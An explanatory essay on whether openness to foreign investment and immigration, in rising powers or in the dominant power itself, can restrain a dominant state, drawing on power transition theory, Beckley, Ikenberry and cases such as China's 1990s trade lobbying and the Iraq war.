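# Open integration of rising powers as a check on a dominant power

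## The idea and the terms it uses

States differ in their openness, or willingness to admit foreign investment and immigrants. Economists study openness mainly because it may affect how fast a country grows. Several scholars of international relations hope it can also limit what the world's strongest state imposes on others, either because open countries grow strong enough to resist that state or because foreigners with money and careers inside it gain some influence over its conduct. Some people in the debate on artificial intelligence (AI), where one country's companies might get far ahead of the rest, share this hope.

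The dominant power is the state with the most economic and military power at a given time, such as Britain for much of the nineteenth century or the United States today. *Regional Challenge*, a book chapter by Kugler and Tamen from the early 2000s, describes it as a recognised leader that manages a coalition of countries with similar preferences about international rules. The chapter avoids the word "hegemon", though many other writers use the two terms for the same country. A rising power is a state whose share of world economic or military power is growing quickly relative to the dominant power's. China after 2000 is the obvious example. Michael Beckley's *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (2025) reports that China's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's output) rose from 12 to 41 per cent of America's in a decade, measured in dollars.

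### From openness to restraint

The idea is that an open country attracts foreign capital and people, which make its economy grow faster than it otherwise would. The foreigners who invest or move there also gain a stake in the country, meaning something they would lose if it failed or turned hostile, such as shares, loans, wages or the right to live there. The growth or the stake then makes it harder for a dominant power to get its way. Growth and stake are separate routes to that end, because a country can grow rich on foreign money whose owners have no influence, or have many foreign owners without growing.

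Any one of these steps, including attraction, can fail while the others succeed. Foreign capital arrives as foreign direct investment (FDI) or portfolio investment. FDI gives the owner lasting influence over a business, which by convention means 10 per cent or more of the voting shares, and portfolio investment covers smaller holdings. A Korean carmaker that builds a plant in Alabama is a direct investor, while a Norwegian nurse whose pension fund owns a small share of Apple is a portfolio investor. A country can legally allow both kinds of investment without attracting either, and its people may well leave for other countries. Beckley cites a study of Indians who sat the 2010 entrance examination for the country's elite technology institutes. Eight years later, over a third of the top thousand candidates had left India, as had more than 60 of the top hundred. In a 2026 interview with Tufts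 Now, he counted the ability to attract immigrants among America's great structural advantages, "at least up until now". A rising power that opens its borders to talent therefore competes with the dominant power for it, usually from the weaker position.

Growth may also disappoint. Kugler and Tamen argue that a country's growth comes from within, above all from what they call political capacity, a government's ability to draw resources from its population and manage the economy. In their model, outside economic intervention does not change a country's growth path. They reject the idea that foreigners can supply growth to a badly run state, but they do not object to openness itself, since they observe that most countries that chose open, competitive economies developed successfully.

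The stake's value depends on the host government's restraint. Foreign owners fear expropriation, which includes outright seizure as well as taxes, forced sales or controls that leave the owner with a worthless title. A government that wants their money has to make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the government worse off. With a mortgage, for example, the bank lends because a borrower who stops paying loses the house. Lenders can't repossess a state's property in the same way, so states rely on weaker substitutes, such as their wish to borrow again. A state that no longer needs anyone's money has less reason to keep its promise.

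Strength gives a country the means to resist pressure, but it doesn't determine whose pressure the country will resist. Even a rich country with contented investors may side with the dominant power or stay out of the dispute, and so restrain nobody. A Carnegie Endowment report on emerging powers advises Washington to accept that most of them will keep close diplomatic and economic ties with China, and probably with Russia too.

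### Three meanings of "check"

A check on a dominant power can mean a counterweight, a restraint from within, or a set of shared rules. Writers often switch between these meanings, although each depends on different steps and sometimes requires a different country to be open.

The counterweight is the oldest notion. Other countries become strong enough, alone or together, that the dominant power cannot impose its will on them without unacceptable losses. People who advise rising powers to grow on foreign capital and immigrants rely on this meaning. Their argument depends almost entirely on growth, so it hardly matters whether the foreigners have any say. The resistance need not be military. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, point to "soft balancing", in which weaker states use diplomacy, economic pressure and international institutions to frustrate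 a stronger one. The counterweight argument is also made from the side of strong states, as when the Carnegie report takes an American perspective and recommends strengthening emerging powers as a bulwark against China.

Restraint from within requires the dominant power itself to be open. Foreigners who own its companies, lend to its government or lobby its legislature can discourage policies that hurt them. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry mean this when they call American leadership a "penetrated hegemony". Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal that companies building general AI be open to shareholders from all over the world relies mostly on the same kind of restraint. The growth step can work against the purpose here, because capital and talent that flow into the dominant power make it stronger. Restraint then depends on whether a stake brings influence, since a stake by itself supplies only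 a motive. The Norwegian nurse, for example, would lose money if Washington wrecked Apple but can do almost nothing about it.

Open integration binds the rising power and the dominant power to the same rules. Kugler and Tamen are its most explicit advocates. They welcomed China's entry into the World Trade Organization and proposed that NATO, or some body like it, eventually take in Russia, China and India. They aim to preserve the existing order through a change of leader, so the rules restrain the newcomer at least as much as the incumbent. Under a useful test from He and colleagues, the rules would really have changed if China took over leadership of the International Monetary Fund and lent without conditions, but not if voting shares merely shifted.

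Kugler and Tamen also find that states with security agreements seldom fight each other, whether or not they have trade agreements too, but states with only trade agreements fight about as often as states with neither. The comparison probably overstates how much security agreements prevent conflict, because governments tend to sign them with countries they already trust. Even so, it gives little reason to expect trade agreements alone to prevent conflict. The result does not necessarily apply to foreign investment and migration, which create different ties.

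The word "stake" is also used in two senses. The Carnegie report expresses the hope that stronger emerging powers will have a stake in a peaceful world order, meaning a rising state's interest in the system. The other sense is a foreign investor's interest in a state, and evidence about either kind of stake is weak evidence about the other.

### Why a challenger's approach is thought dangerous

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in the 1950s and tested with Jacek Kugler, is a serious challenge to the counterweight argument. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1981) argue that war is more likely when great powers are nearly equal and less likely when one is much stronger, the reverse of the traditional balance-of-power doctrine. In their account, the dominant power and its friends drew up the international order and divided its benefits before the newcomer was strong,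 and they are rarely willing to give it more than a small share. As the newcomer grows and expects to grow further, it comes to resent its place. It puts up with the arrangement while it is much weaker because it would lose a war. Near parity, which researchers in this tradition often set at about 80 per cent of the leader's capabilities, it has a real chance of winning. Whether it fights then depends on how satisfied it is with the existing rules. A dissatisfied challenger may go to war, but one that likes the rules has little to fight for and may overtake the leader peacefully, much as the United States overtook Britain.

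Open integration can bring a rising power foreign capital and immigrants that help it approach parity with the dominant power, which Organski and Kugler consider the most dangerous stage. The danger shrinks if the same ties make the rising power content with the international order. However, satisfaction is the least understood part of the theory. Kugler and Tamen concede that researchers have little consensus on what changes it, and they do not try to forecast it.

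Rosemary Foot, writing in Toje's collection *Will China's Rise Be Peaceful?* (2018), also objects that the theory relies on gross material power and neglects the choices of governments, and she lists economic interdependence among the forces that restrain both Washington and Beijing. Economists who treat war as failed bargaining question why a rise that everyone can see would lead to a major war, since other countries should concede a little at each stage and keep grievances from piling up. The historical record is also hard to interpret. Graham Allison, who popularised the danger as the "Thucydides Trap", counted sixteen cases since the fifteenth century in which a rising power challenged an incumbent, and three quarters ended in war. Toje notes that all of those wars came before nuclear weapons, and he and his colleagues base much of their own optimism on nuclear deterrence.

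The theory also has political uses. Xi Jinping invoked the Thucydides Trap at the 2026 Beijing summit, and the Heritage Foundation's *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap* suggests he did so partly because the phrase describes China as the rising power.

### Whether any power is still rising

Beckley's 2025 essay challenges the premise of rising powers, arguing that no country is now rising fast enough to overturn the world balance of power and that none may do so again. Industrialisation once gave states technology that multiplied output per worker, growing populations and armies able to conquer, all at once. Five new great powers appeared between 1850 and 1949, and only China has since. Productivity growth, which ran at 3 to 4 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, has fallen close to zero. Nearly two thirds of humanity live in countries with birth rates below replacement. Cheap weapons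 and nuclear arsenals have made conquest unattractive.

On this account, China has already peaked. Its GDP fell from 70 to 64 per cent of America's between 2020 and 2024, and over the next 25 years it is projected to lose about 240 million working-age adults while the United States gains about eight million. India has a young population, but nearly a quarter of its working-age adults had never attended school as of 2020. The demographic argument is the strongest, because most of the people who will be of working age in 25 years have already been born. But China's demographic decline also shows how wrong such forecasts can be. Kugler and Tamen expected its population to keep growing for a generation or more and its economy to become the world's largest within fifty years.

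The GDP comparison is weaker evidence. At market exchange rates, a strong dollar or high American inflation lowers China's share even in years when China's real output grows faster than America's. Beckley reasonably defends dollar GDP as the best measure of purchasing power abroad, but China does not pay dollars for the ships and missiles it builds at home. Other scholars are divided. America's relative decline "appears inevitable" to He and colleagues, whereas 9DASHLINE's *The problem is not a power transition* agrees with Beckley that China is not overtaking the United States and argues that the danger comes from China's dissatisfaction.

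If Beckley is right, the counterweight argument has a serious problem, because no rising power could serve as the counterweight. Openness could bring stagnant countries some of the people and capital they lack, and Beckley himself sees promise in pairing ageing societies that have savings with young ones that have workers. But no plausible immigration policy would replace the workers China is expected to lose, who outnumber the entire labour force of the European Union. Smaller countries could gain far more in proportion to their size and still be too small to balance a dominant power.

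Restraint from within and shared rules would then have to check the dominant power, and Beckley gives a reason to doubt them too. He argues that the United States protected allies, shared technology and opened its markets during the Cold War because containing a rival required it. Without a rival, he says, it is turning into a "rogue superpower" with little sense of obligation beyond itself. If he is right, the dominant power stays open to outsiders partly because it needs their help against a rival, and the disappearance of rising powers would weaken every kind of check at once.

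The end of rising powers would not make the world safe in the meantime either. Beckley argued earlier, in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, that a rising power becomes most dangerous when its growth slows, because the boom has given it the means to expand and the slowdown gives it a motive. A country that had risen on foreign money and workers could be especially exposed to this, since both can leave.

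AI is the largest uncertainty in the forecast. Beckley mentions predictions that it will raise world output by 30 per cent a year, but sides with the economists who expect about one percentage point of extra growth. Among other evidence, he cites clumsy robots and a survey in which roughly 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no material effect on profits, though this reflects how businesses used the technology only up to 2025. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI affects population, productivity and political capacity, the factors from which the theory derives national power. A country short of workers might then rise without immigrants. But the dominant country may be best placed to do so, since Beckley credits the United States with five times China's AI computing power. At the extreme, a leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage,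 meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. He and colleagues think a monopoly on such a breakthrough is unlikely in the near term, because advanced technologies spread quickly.

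## The case for rising with foreign capital and immigrants

A country that hopes to become a counterweight first has to catch up with the dominant power, which may take decades if it relies on its own savings and workers. The argument for openness is that foreign capital and immigrants can speed this up, and that foreigners who profit from the country's rise may persuade their own governments to accept it. Few writers make the whole argument in one place. Economists supply most of the part about growth and political scientists most of the part about acceptance, usually for other purposes.

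### How foreigners could speed up growth

The simplest gain from foreign capital is more investment. Foreign money lets a country build more factories and power stations than the savings of its own households and firms would pay for. *Blueprint for America* (2016), an American policy collection, explains that when foreigners sell a country more than they buy from it, they spend the difference on its assets. Broadly speaking, a country that takes in more capital than it sends abroad therefore has to import more than it exports. China has done the opposite since the mid-1990s, running surpluses and lending the proceeds abroad while foreign companies built plants on its soil. On balance it got no extra savings from abroad, but it did benefit from the foreign companies' know-how.

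Monge-Naranjo (2018), in *Markets, Externalities, and the Dynamic Gains of Openness*, models how business know-how spreads. Foreign managers set up firms in a developing country and hire young locals, who learn the business and may later run firms of their own. Workers pay for some of this learning by accepting lower wages, as trainee accountants do at a prestigious firm. The rest spreads free to everyone in the country. But the foreign firms also bid up wages, which lowers the profits local entrepreneurs can expect and so weakens the incentive to acquire skills. In the model, a country catches up fully only when paid learning dominates, and where free learning is important, openness can leave the country worse off. With standard values for the main parameters, though, most developing countries gain a great deal, roughly ten times the immediate benefit of having better managers.

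These results favour openness most strongly for countries far behind. Near the technological frontier, openness can slow growth if ideas spread mainly by leakage, because locals have little left to learn and the competition still discourages them. But a rising power can approach parity through size, as India might, while its typical firm remains far from the frontier, so it would still have plenty to learn late in its rise.

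Foreign firms also bring competition. An inefficient manufacturer can survive for years in a protected market, but a foreign rival nearby forces it to improve or close. If it closes, its workers move to firms that can use them better. Monge-Naranjo regards this upheaval as a necessary part of the gain.

Immigration adds workers who can start at once, unlike newborn children, and often after another country has paid for their schooling. Quartz's *Benjamin Franklin's strategy to make the US an economic superpower worked once* recommends "claiming more of the world's people—not more of the world's land" as the modern route to national power. The gains can be large because the same person usually produces far more in a well-run economy than in a poor one. Crikey reports an estimate by the economist Michael Clemens that moving less than 5 per cent of poor regions' people to richer countries would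 yield more than abolishing every barrier to goods and capital. Most of that gain goes to the migrants, but their output counts towards the host's GDP. A rising power can attract them in large numbers only once it pays better than the places they come from.

A few immigrants have a disproportionate effect. *Strategic high skill immigration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on the American atomic bomb, and Qian Xuesen. Qian helped develop American rocketry, came under suspicion as a communist, spent five years under house arrest and left in 1955 for China, where he led its missile programme. National Security Journal argues that immigrants also bring ideas and global connections into an economy faster than closed systems can. An engineer who has moved abroad knows which firms back home make good components and whom to call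 there, and such contacts can lead to deals that strangers would consider too risky.

### A worked example

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much capital, labour and productivity each contribute to economic growth. They multiply the growth of capital by capital's share of national income and the growth of the workforce by labour's share, then attribute the remaining growth to productivity.

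Suppose the dominant economy has a size of 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the rising one has a size of 60 and grows by 4 per cent. They reach parity after about 26 years. Now suppose foreigners also invest the equivalent of 3 per cent of the rising power's GDP there each year. If its capital stock is worth three times GDP, the inflow enlarges that stock by 1 per cent a year. With a capital share of 0.4, growth rises by 0.4 percentage points and the economies reach parity after 22 years. If immigration also adds 1 per cent a year to the workforce, and labour's share is 0.6, growth rises by another 0.6 points and they reach parity after 18 years.

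| What the rising power admits | Annual growth | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0% | 26 |
| Foreign capital | 4.4% | 22 |
| Immigrants | 4.6% | 20 |
| Both | 5.0% | 18 |

One extra point of growth shortens the wait by a third because the gap closes at the difference between the two growth rates, and that difference rises from two points to three.

Foreign capital and immigrants also work better together. A country with 1 per cent more workers needs 1 per cent more capital to keep them all as well equipped as before, and foreign investors bring that capital. Otherwise, the larger workforce would have to share the old machines. Without immigrants, the boost from foreign capital would gradually fade as the country ran short of people to operate the new machines.

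The example ignores wear and tear and assumes that foreign money adds to domestic investment without displacing any, and that immigrants have average skills. It also leaves out know-how and inventions, which could speed up the rise considerably. The dominant power keeps growing at 2 per cent and doesn't respond, although it could admit more immigrants too, as *Possible way of reducing great power war probability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes for the United States. An extra 1 per cent a year is also a lot to assume for a very large country. China would need more than seven million additional workers every year, and well over a hundred million by the time it caught up.

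Output and the workforce both grow one percentage point faster than before, so output per worker still rises at 4 per cent and the country gets richer per head no faster than it did. Faster growth in total output is enough for a counterweight, which needs size, but a government might find it harder to persuade its own citizens to accept the policy.

### Who receives the extra output

GDP counts everything produced inside a country, whoever owns it. Gross national income counts what residents earn, so it leaves out profits and interest that belong to foreigners and includes what residents earn on assets abroad. Ireland, where foreign multinationals book large profits, has a GDP far above its national income. A power that relies on foreign capital to grow will likewise look stronger by GDP than by what its own people can spend.

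After ten years of both inflows in the example, foreigners own assets worth about 24 per cent of GDP. (Ten years of capital inflows at 3 per cent of GDP would total 30 per cent if GDP had not grown.) At a 7 per cent return, they earn about 1.7 per cent of GDP a year. By then their capital has raised GDP by about 4 per cent, so they receive a little under half of what it adds. Replacing worn-out machines would use up much of the rest.

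Immigrants receive more, since after ten years they make up over 9 per cent of the workforce and, at average wages, earn nearly 6 per cent of GDP. National income includes those wages because people who settle in a country are its residents, but it excludes the pay of seasonal workers from abroad. Remittances, the money immigrants send to their families, come out of wages that have already been counted, so they reduce neither GDP nor national income. If immigrants sent home a fifth of their pay, their families would receive a little over 1 per cent of the rising power's GDP each year.

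Foreign owners and immigrants together get roughly four fifths of the extra output. Existing residents gain mainly through taxes on the newcomers and whatever they learn from them, so they might understandably object. In *International Capital Markets and American Economic Growth, 1820–1914*, Davis and Cull (2002) describe intense hostility to foreign investment in Latin America and the American West, though people in Canada and the eastern United States welcomed it. This division of the gains helps the political half of the argument, however, because it gives many outsiders a good deal to lose.

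### Why outsiders might defend the rise

A company with factories in a rising power loses money if its own government imposes tariffs or sanctions on that country, and it could lose the factories in a war. These losses fall on a few large firms that can afford lobbyists, while any benefit of containing a rival is spread over the whole population. Papayoanou, in *Power Ties*, a study of the great powers since the late nineteenth century, argues that "a great power's economic ties generate powerful domestic economic interests". Those interests affect whether its leader can raise support for opposing a threatening state. Because the dominant power's own citizens do the lobbying, this check requires the rising power to let them invest but does not require the dominant power to give foreigners any access.

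China's campaign for normal trade access in the 1990s fits this closely. Chinese goods received ordinary US tariffs under most-favoured-nation status, and in 1993 President Clinton made renewal of that status conditional on human rights. Hung (2021), in *The periphery in the making of globalization*, uses Chinese and American sources to trace how the Chinese state "mobilized and coordinated dominant US corporations" against the policy, a method Hung calls "lobbying by proxy". Clinton dropped the condition in 1994. Beijing also courted legislators. Eleven members of Congress visited China in 1992, and 61 went between June 1993 and May 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Knew U.S. Political Bottom Line*. The Nation's *The New China Hands* reports that only a few dozen firms lobbied for China in 1990, and that a business coalition for trade with China later had 800 members.

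The lobbying peaked in 2000, when Congress considered making the trade status permanent. In *Clinton's China Two-Step*, Kagan (2000) called American business "the iron fist inside the administration's velvet glove" and reported that the head of the US Chamber of Commerce had publicly warned members who opposed the bill. Public Citizen's *Purchasing Power* counted at least $113.1 million in corporate spending on the campaign, which succeeded despite broad public opposition.

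Kagan and Public Citizen were critics and had reason to play up the role of business. Even so, Clinton's reversal within a year is good evidence that a rising power can recruit allies among the dominant power's companies, though weaker evidence that those companies can get their government to accept a near-equal. In the 1990s China's economy was roughly a tenth the size of America's, and its growth seemed to do Washington little harm. By 2018 it was about two thirds the size, and business opposition did not stop the Trump administration's tariffs. Since January 2025 Washington has also restricted American investment in Chinese chips and AI, which limits China's ability to win more allies through such investment.

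Small shareholders can't lobby like multinationals, but they can vote. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) randomly assigned Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to likely voters before Israel's 2015 election and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks. Trading shifted votes towards parties that favoured the peace process. Voters had no direct financial reason to choose those parties, but trading made them more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Israeli assets shifted votes about as much as Palestinian ones, partly because they performed better and their owners took more interest. So owning assets on the other side may matter less than the argument implies.

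Immigration might also give other countries a stake in good relations with a rising power. *Strategic high skill immigration* argues that when talented people can move freely, more of their social ties and investments end up in one place, which makes war less likely. Families who live on remittances have an interest in good relations with the country where the money is earned, and a government with millions of citizens working there has to consider them before it joins sanctions against it. But these families are scattered and often poor, so they are weaker lobbyists than companies. Most of them also live outside the dominant power, because people usually migrate for work from poorer countries to richer ones. A rising power would attract many more Nepalis or Nigerians than Americans. Immigration might therefore keep third countries out of a hostile coalition, but the rising power would have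 to rely mostly on investors for support inside the dominant power.

A rising power that shuts foreigners out has few foreign friends and may make enemies of the companies it excludes. In *The Challenge of Hegemony*, Lobell distinguishes "liberal" from "imperial" contenders and describes how Britain cooperated with the liberal ones before the First World War. Ernstsen and Lobell (2021), in *The liberal international trading order (LITO) in an era of shifting capabilities*, explain this by how a contender's commercial policy shifts the balance between rival coalitions inside the leading state. An open contender strengthens the exporters and bankers who want cooperation, while a closed one strengthens the protectionists. Japan had very little foreign investment in the 1980s, and American chipmakers struggled to sell there. They petitioned Washington in 1985, and in 1987 it imposed punitive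 tariffs on some Japanese electronics.

Yet Japan had already grown rich by then. Paul (2021) notes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew through trade without opening much to outsiders, and that Western markets stayed open to them largely for geopolitical reasons. America wanted them as allies, but a country it sees as a rival can't count on the same access to those markets, so it needs support from business more than they did.

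These friendships do not necessarily keep the peace. Papayoanou warns that extensive economic ties can make war more likely. If business interests stop a leader from mobilising against an aggressive state, that state may conclude that nobody will resist it. Mulligan and Levy similarly argue in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914* that interdependence raised the cost of a general war but also helped create the conditions for one. Investors defend a relationship because it is profitable, and it may remain profitable until shortly before the rising power attacks another state.

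## The case that an open dominant power is easier to restrain

American companies could lobby for China in the 1990s because the US government is open to lobbying. Some scholars argue that foreign governments and firms can use the same access, and that this makes a dominant power less frightening and easier to restrain. They start by asking why Germany and Japan stayed in their alliances with the United States and kept American troops on their soil after the Soviet Union collapsed. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, had expected other states to band together against the United States, and Germany and Japan were the obvious candidates.

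Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, attribute this to five features of relations among the Western democracies. The openness they describe is mostly political access and trade. They discuss foreign investment mainly in connection with the companies that lobby in Washington, and they give immigration almost no role.

### Five ways to make power less frightening

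Their term "co-binding" describes states tying each other down in institutions that constrain them all. NATO is the main example. A government can drop an ordinary alliance when it becomes inconvenient, but NATO's members plan their forces jointly and run an international command, so leaving is slow and difficult. This integration made German rearmament tolerable to Germany's neighbours after the Second World War. It also gave Europeans some assurance that the Americans would neither go home nor act without warning. The European Coal and Steel Community similarly pooled the heavy industries a country needs to wage war.

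Deudney and Ikenberry use the term "penetrated hegemony" for a dominant power whose government other states can influence, which gives those states less reason to fear it. The United States makes policy fairly openly and spreads power among many offices, so a foreign government can usually see a decision coming and find someone to lobby about it. Officials, companies and experts from allied countries also deal with each other constantly, which gradually brings their preferences closer together. Japanese firms, for example, gained considerable influence over American trade policy, although Americans had no comparable access in Tokyo. Deudney and Ikenberry consider this imbalance useful because it compensated Japan for depending on a much stronger ally. They suspect that Japan would have met more resistance as a dominant power, since outsiders find its government harder to influence.

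Deudney and Ikenberry call Germany and Japan "semi-sovereign" great powers. Both are legally as independent as any other state, but their constitutions commit them to purely defensive forces and they have forgone nuclear weapons. These limits mainly reassure their neighbours, who might otherwise arm against them. Deudney and Ikenberry predict that the Western order would probably not last if the two countries became ordinary great powers, and they accept that its survival would cast doubt on their theory. Both countries have since raised military spending considerably, but within their alliances and without nuclear weapons, so the prediction has not been fully tested.

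Economic openness eases the worry that a trading partner will gain more from a deal and spend the difference on arms. The argument is that advanced economies gain so much from openness that their governments have good reason to build institutions that remove this worry. It is also hard to tell which country is gaining more. For example, Germany and Japan led the United States in many high-technology industries in the late 1980s but had lost that lead a decade later. American planners also hoped that trade would strengthen democracy abroad and leave fewer hostile governments.

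The last factor is a shared civic identity. People across the West broadly agree on democracy, individual rights, markets and toleration, and they expect less harm from foreigners who share those values. Deudney and Ikenberry admit that this is hard to quantify. Their later working paper, *Democratic Internationalism*, finds that cooperation among democracies is weak even though most of the world has become democratic, which suggests that shared values do little on their own.

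All five features developed in the same countries while the Soviet Union threatened them, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. That uncertainty matters for a rising power outside the group, such as China. China trades with the United States and has had powerful friends in Washington, but it belongs to no American alliance and does not share the civic identity. The theory gives little reason to think that access alone would reassure it.

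### The bargain after a major war

A state strong enough to dominate others needs a reason to accept limits. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, looks for that reason in the settlements that follow great wars, when one state is suddenly far more powerful than the others. That state can dominate the others, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or build institutions that turn its temporary lead into a lasting order.

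Weaker states fear that the leading state will dominate or abandon them, and they can resist it or hold out for better terms. The leading state therefore offers to act through agreed rules and to consult them before using its power. In return, they accept its leadership and do not form a coalition against it. The leading state gives up some of what it could seize now in exchange for cooperation it does not have to enforce and rules that will still suit it after its lead has shrunk.

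An invented example shows how both sides can gain from an agreement. Suppose the leader can force the others to hand over 10 units a year for twenty years, at an enforcement cost of 4 units a year, and is then too weak to force anything for the next twenty. It nets 120 units and the others lose 200. If they instead agree on 4 units a year for all forty years, with no enforcement, the leader receives 160 units and the others pay 160, so each side is 40 units better off. But the leader could do better by cheating in any of the first twenty years, when it is strongest, and the weaker states could do better by leaving in any of the last twenty.

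The bargain therefore needs institutions that are hard to escape. Ikenberry thinks democracies build such institutions better than autocracies do, partly because outsiders can watch and influence democracies' decisions. He compares the result to a constitution, which limits the "returns to power". Just as a party that loses an election keeps its rights and can run again, a state that loses a dispute under good rules does not risk everything.

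Of the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, only the last fits the model well. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain sought a general security guarantee, but the autocracies could not make binding promises, and Tsar Alexander's foreign policy was personal and eccentric. In 1919 most of the Western victors were democracies, yet Woodrow Wilson's settlement also failed. Ikenberry blames Wilson's stubbornness and a series of missed opportunities, but the Senate's refusal to ratify the treaty suggests a deeper problem. Divided government gives foreigners somewhere to lobby, but it can also stop a president from committing to them. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the United Nations, NATO and the alliance with Japan.

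The Soviet threat gave those allies a separate reason to cooperate, so Ikenberry relies heavily on the 1990s, when the alliances outlasted that threat. Their survival is fair evidence that they did more than oppose Moscow, but weaker evidence that they restrained Washington. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, concedes that even in Europe "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal".

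His comparison of Europe with East Asia is more troubling for the theory. In Europe the United States wanted a great deal, including a united western half with a secure place for Germany, so it bargained and accepted some limits. In East Asia it was more dominant and wanted less, so it made pacts with individual countries and kept its freedom of action. *After Victory* argues that a large lead makes an institutional bargain easier to strike. The Asian case suggests that a large lead can also make the bargain unnecessary, and that what the leader needs from others matters at least as much as its openness.

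### Why a rising power might join

Ikenberry (2008), in *The Rise of China and the Future of the West*, extends the argument to states that had little part in the original bargain. He describes the Western order as "hard to overturn and easy to join". A newcomer can grow rich within this order because markets are open on broadly equal terms. If established powers discriminate against its goods, it can defend itself legally through the World Trade Organization (WTO). It can also gain status through international bodies, since voting power in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) partly reflects economic size.

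The order is hard to overturn because a challenger faces a coalition of rich democracies as well as the United States. Ikenberry expected China's economy to overtake America's around 2020 but remain much smaller than those of the advanced democracies combined. Nuclear weapons also rule out the great wars by which earlier challengers replaced old orders. He therefore advises Washington to strengthen the rules while it is still powerful, as if it did not know its future rank.

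Japan is his most encouraging precedent. Its economy grew from 5 per cent of the size of America's in the late 1940s to over 60 per cent in the early 1990s, and it never challenged the order. But Japan was a disarmed ally under American protection, so it is a poor guide to China.

If the rich democracies stand with Washington, a rising power outside the coalition can do little to counterbalance the United States, and only the coalition's members can restrain it. Rising powers also gain influence slowly within the institutions. When Ikenberry wrote, the United States held 17 per cent of IMF votes and important decisions required 85 per cent, so it could veto them.

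He also considered that Western support for the WTO might fade as China came to champion it, but thought both sides would more likely keep valuing its courts. Instead, Washington blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases from December 2019. The leading state was thus able to disable the legal protection for which a rising power had joined. Ikenberry (2009) had seen this danger in *Liberal Internationalism 3.0*, where he called the United States the "owner and operator" of the order and asked whether it would still support one that gave it fewer privileges.

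### When allies changed American policy

Access matters as a check only if it changes decisions. In *Cooperation among Democracies*, Risse-Kappen (1995) tests this with three cases from years when the United States was far stronger than its allies: the Korean War, the nuclear test ban negotiations of 1958–1963, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He finds that the Europeans and Canadians had more influence than most analysts assume. The allies expected Washington to consult them in good time, could use domestic pressures as leverage in negotiations, and formed coalitions with like-minded Americans inside and outside the government.

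By this account, consultation with allies helped keep the Korean War from spreading into China, discouraged the use of nuclear weapons and made an armistice easier to reach. In the test ban talks, the British pushed a hesitant Washington towards agreement. Both are real instances of restraint, but American presidents had their own reasons to avoid a wider war, and it is hard to know what they would have done if the allies had said nothing.

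But allied influence doesn't always lead to restraint. In his later collection, *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, Risse recalls his work on NATO's 1979 decision on medium-range nuclear missiles. He found that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government had been crucial at every step, although the West German peace movement blamed the Americans for the alliance's nuclear policy.

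The Suez crisis of 1956 is the hardest of Risse's Cold War cases. Britain and France wanted to retake the Suez Canal from Egypt by force, and knew that Washington disagreed. Both sides kept talking through the usual channels for most of the crisis, but the British came to believe that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was misleading them, so they hid their military plans and assumed he would back them in the end. The United States used economic pressure to make Britain, France and Israel give up. Risse argues that Washington could have limited itself to criticism at the United Nations, and that it reacted so harshly because its allies had broken the rule of consultation. Even if he is right, the strong state was enforcing the rule on weaker ones. Britain depended on American help to support the pound, and no ally had comparable leverage over the United States.

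Bures (1997), in *Cooperation within NATO*, compares Korea, Suez and the test ban and concludes that coalitions across borders mattered more to British and French influence than unity among the weaker allies did. This supports the idea of penetrated hegemony, because allies can find partners inside the dominant power's government only if it is open. It also means that foreigners mostly strengthen one side of an existing American debate, and have little influence where there is no such debate.

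### Why access failed over Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 despite open opposition from France and Germany and without a Security Council resolution authorising the war. Allied leaders still had access to President Bush, and the world watched the preparations for months, so the open political system did prevent surprise, as expected from the theory. British pressure helped persuade Bush to go to the United Nations first. Consultation affected the procedure and perhaps the timing, but it did not prevent the war.

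Bush told Congress in 2004 that America needed no "permission slip" to defend itself. Ikenberry's 2005 article explains such behaviour by the absence of a rival superpower. Disagreements with allies did less harm to the United States than they had during the Cold War, and unhappy allies had no rival bloc to join. Terrorism also threatened countries in different ways, whereas the Soviet Union had been a shared threat.

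The allies still made the war harder to fight. NATO as a whole stayed out, so the United States had no ready pool of trained reinforcements beyond its own troops and had to persuade each contributor separately. Some of those governments then faced voters who wanted their soldiers home. This was a weaker kind of check, since it made the policy harder to carry out but came too late to prevent the invasion.

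In the successful cases from the 1950s, Washington needed its allies against the Soviet Union, but in 2003 it believed it could defeat Iraq without most of them. The allies also had weaker partners inside the American system in 2003, since Congress had authorised force in October 2002 and the sceptics in the State Department had lost the main argument. The allies were also divided, with Britain, Spain and Poland supporting the war, though Bures's result suggests that unity alone would not have stopped it. Because these conditions changed together, we can't tell from a handful of cases which was decisive. If it was the need for allies, a dominant power whose AI allowed it to do without them would have little reason to listen to them, however open its government.

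The invasion of Iraq counts heavily against the hope that an open political system restrains a dominant power everywhere, because countries without influence in Washington must rely on an ally to take up their cause. It does not strictly refute Deudney and Ikenberry, who set out to explain relations among Western democracies, a group that did not include Iraq.

### Objections to the theory

Weaker states may go along with a dominant power simply because they cannot resist it. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, sets out several versions of this view. William Wohlforth thinks the American lead is too large for any coalition to overcome. Kenneth Waltz expects a coalition to form eventually but cannot say when. Chalmers Johnson regards the system as a coercive empire whose resentful junior partners will one day turn on it. Each can explain why no state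 was balancing against the United States in 2000, so the lack of balancing in that period does little to support Ikenberry over his critics.

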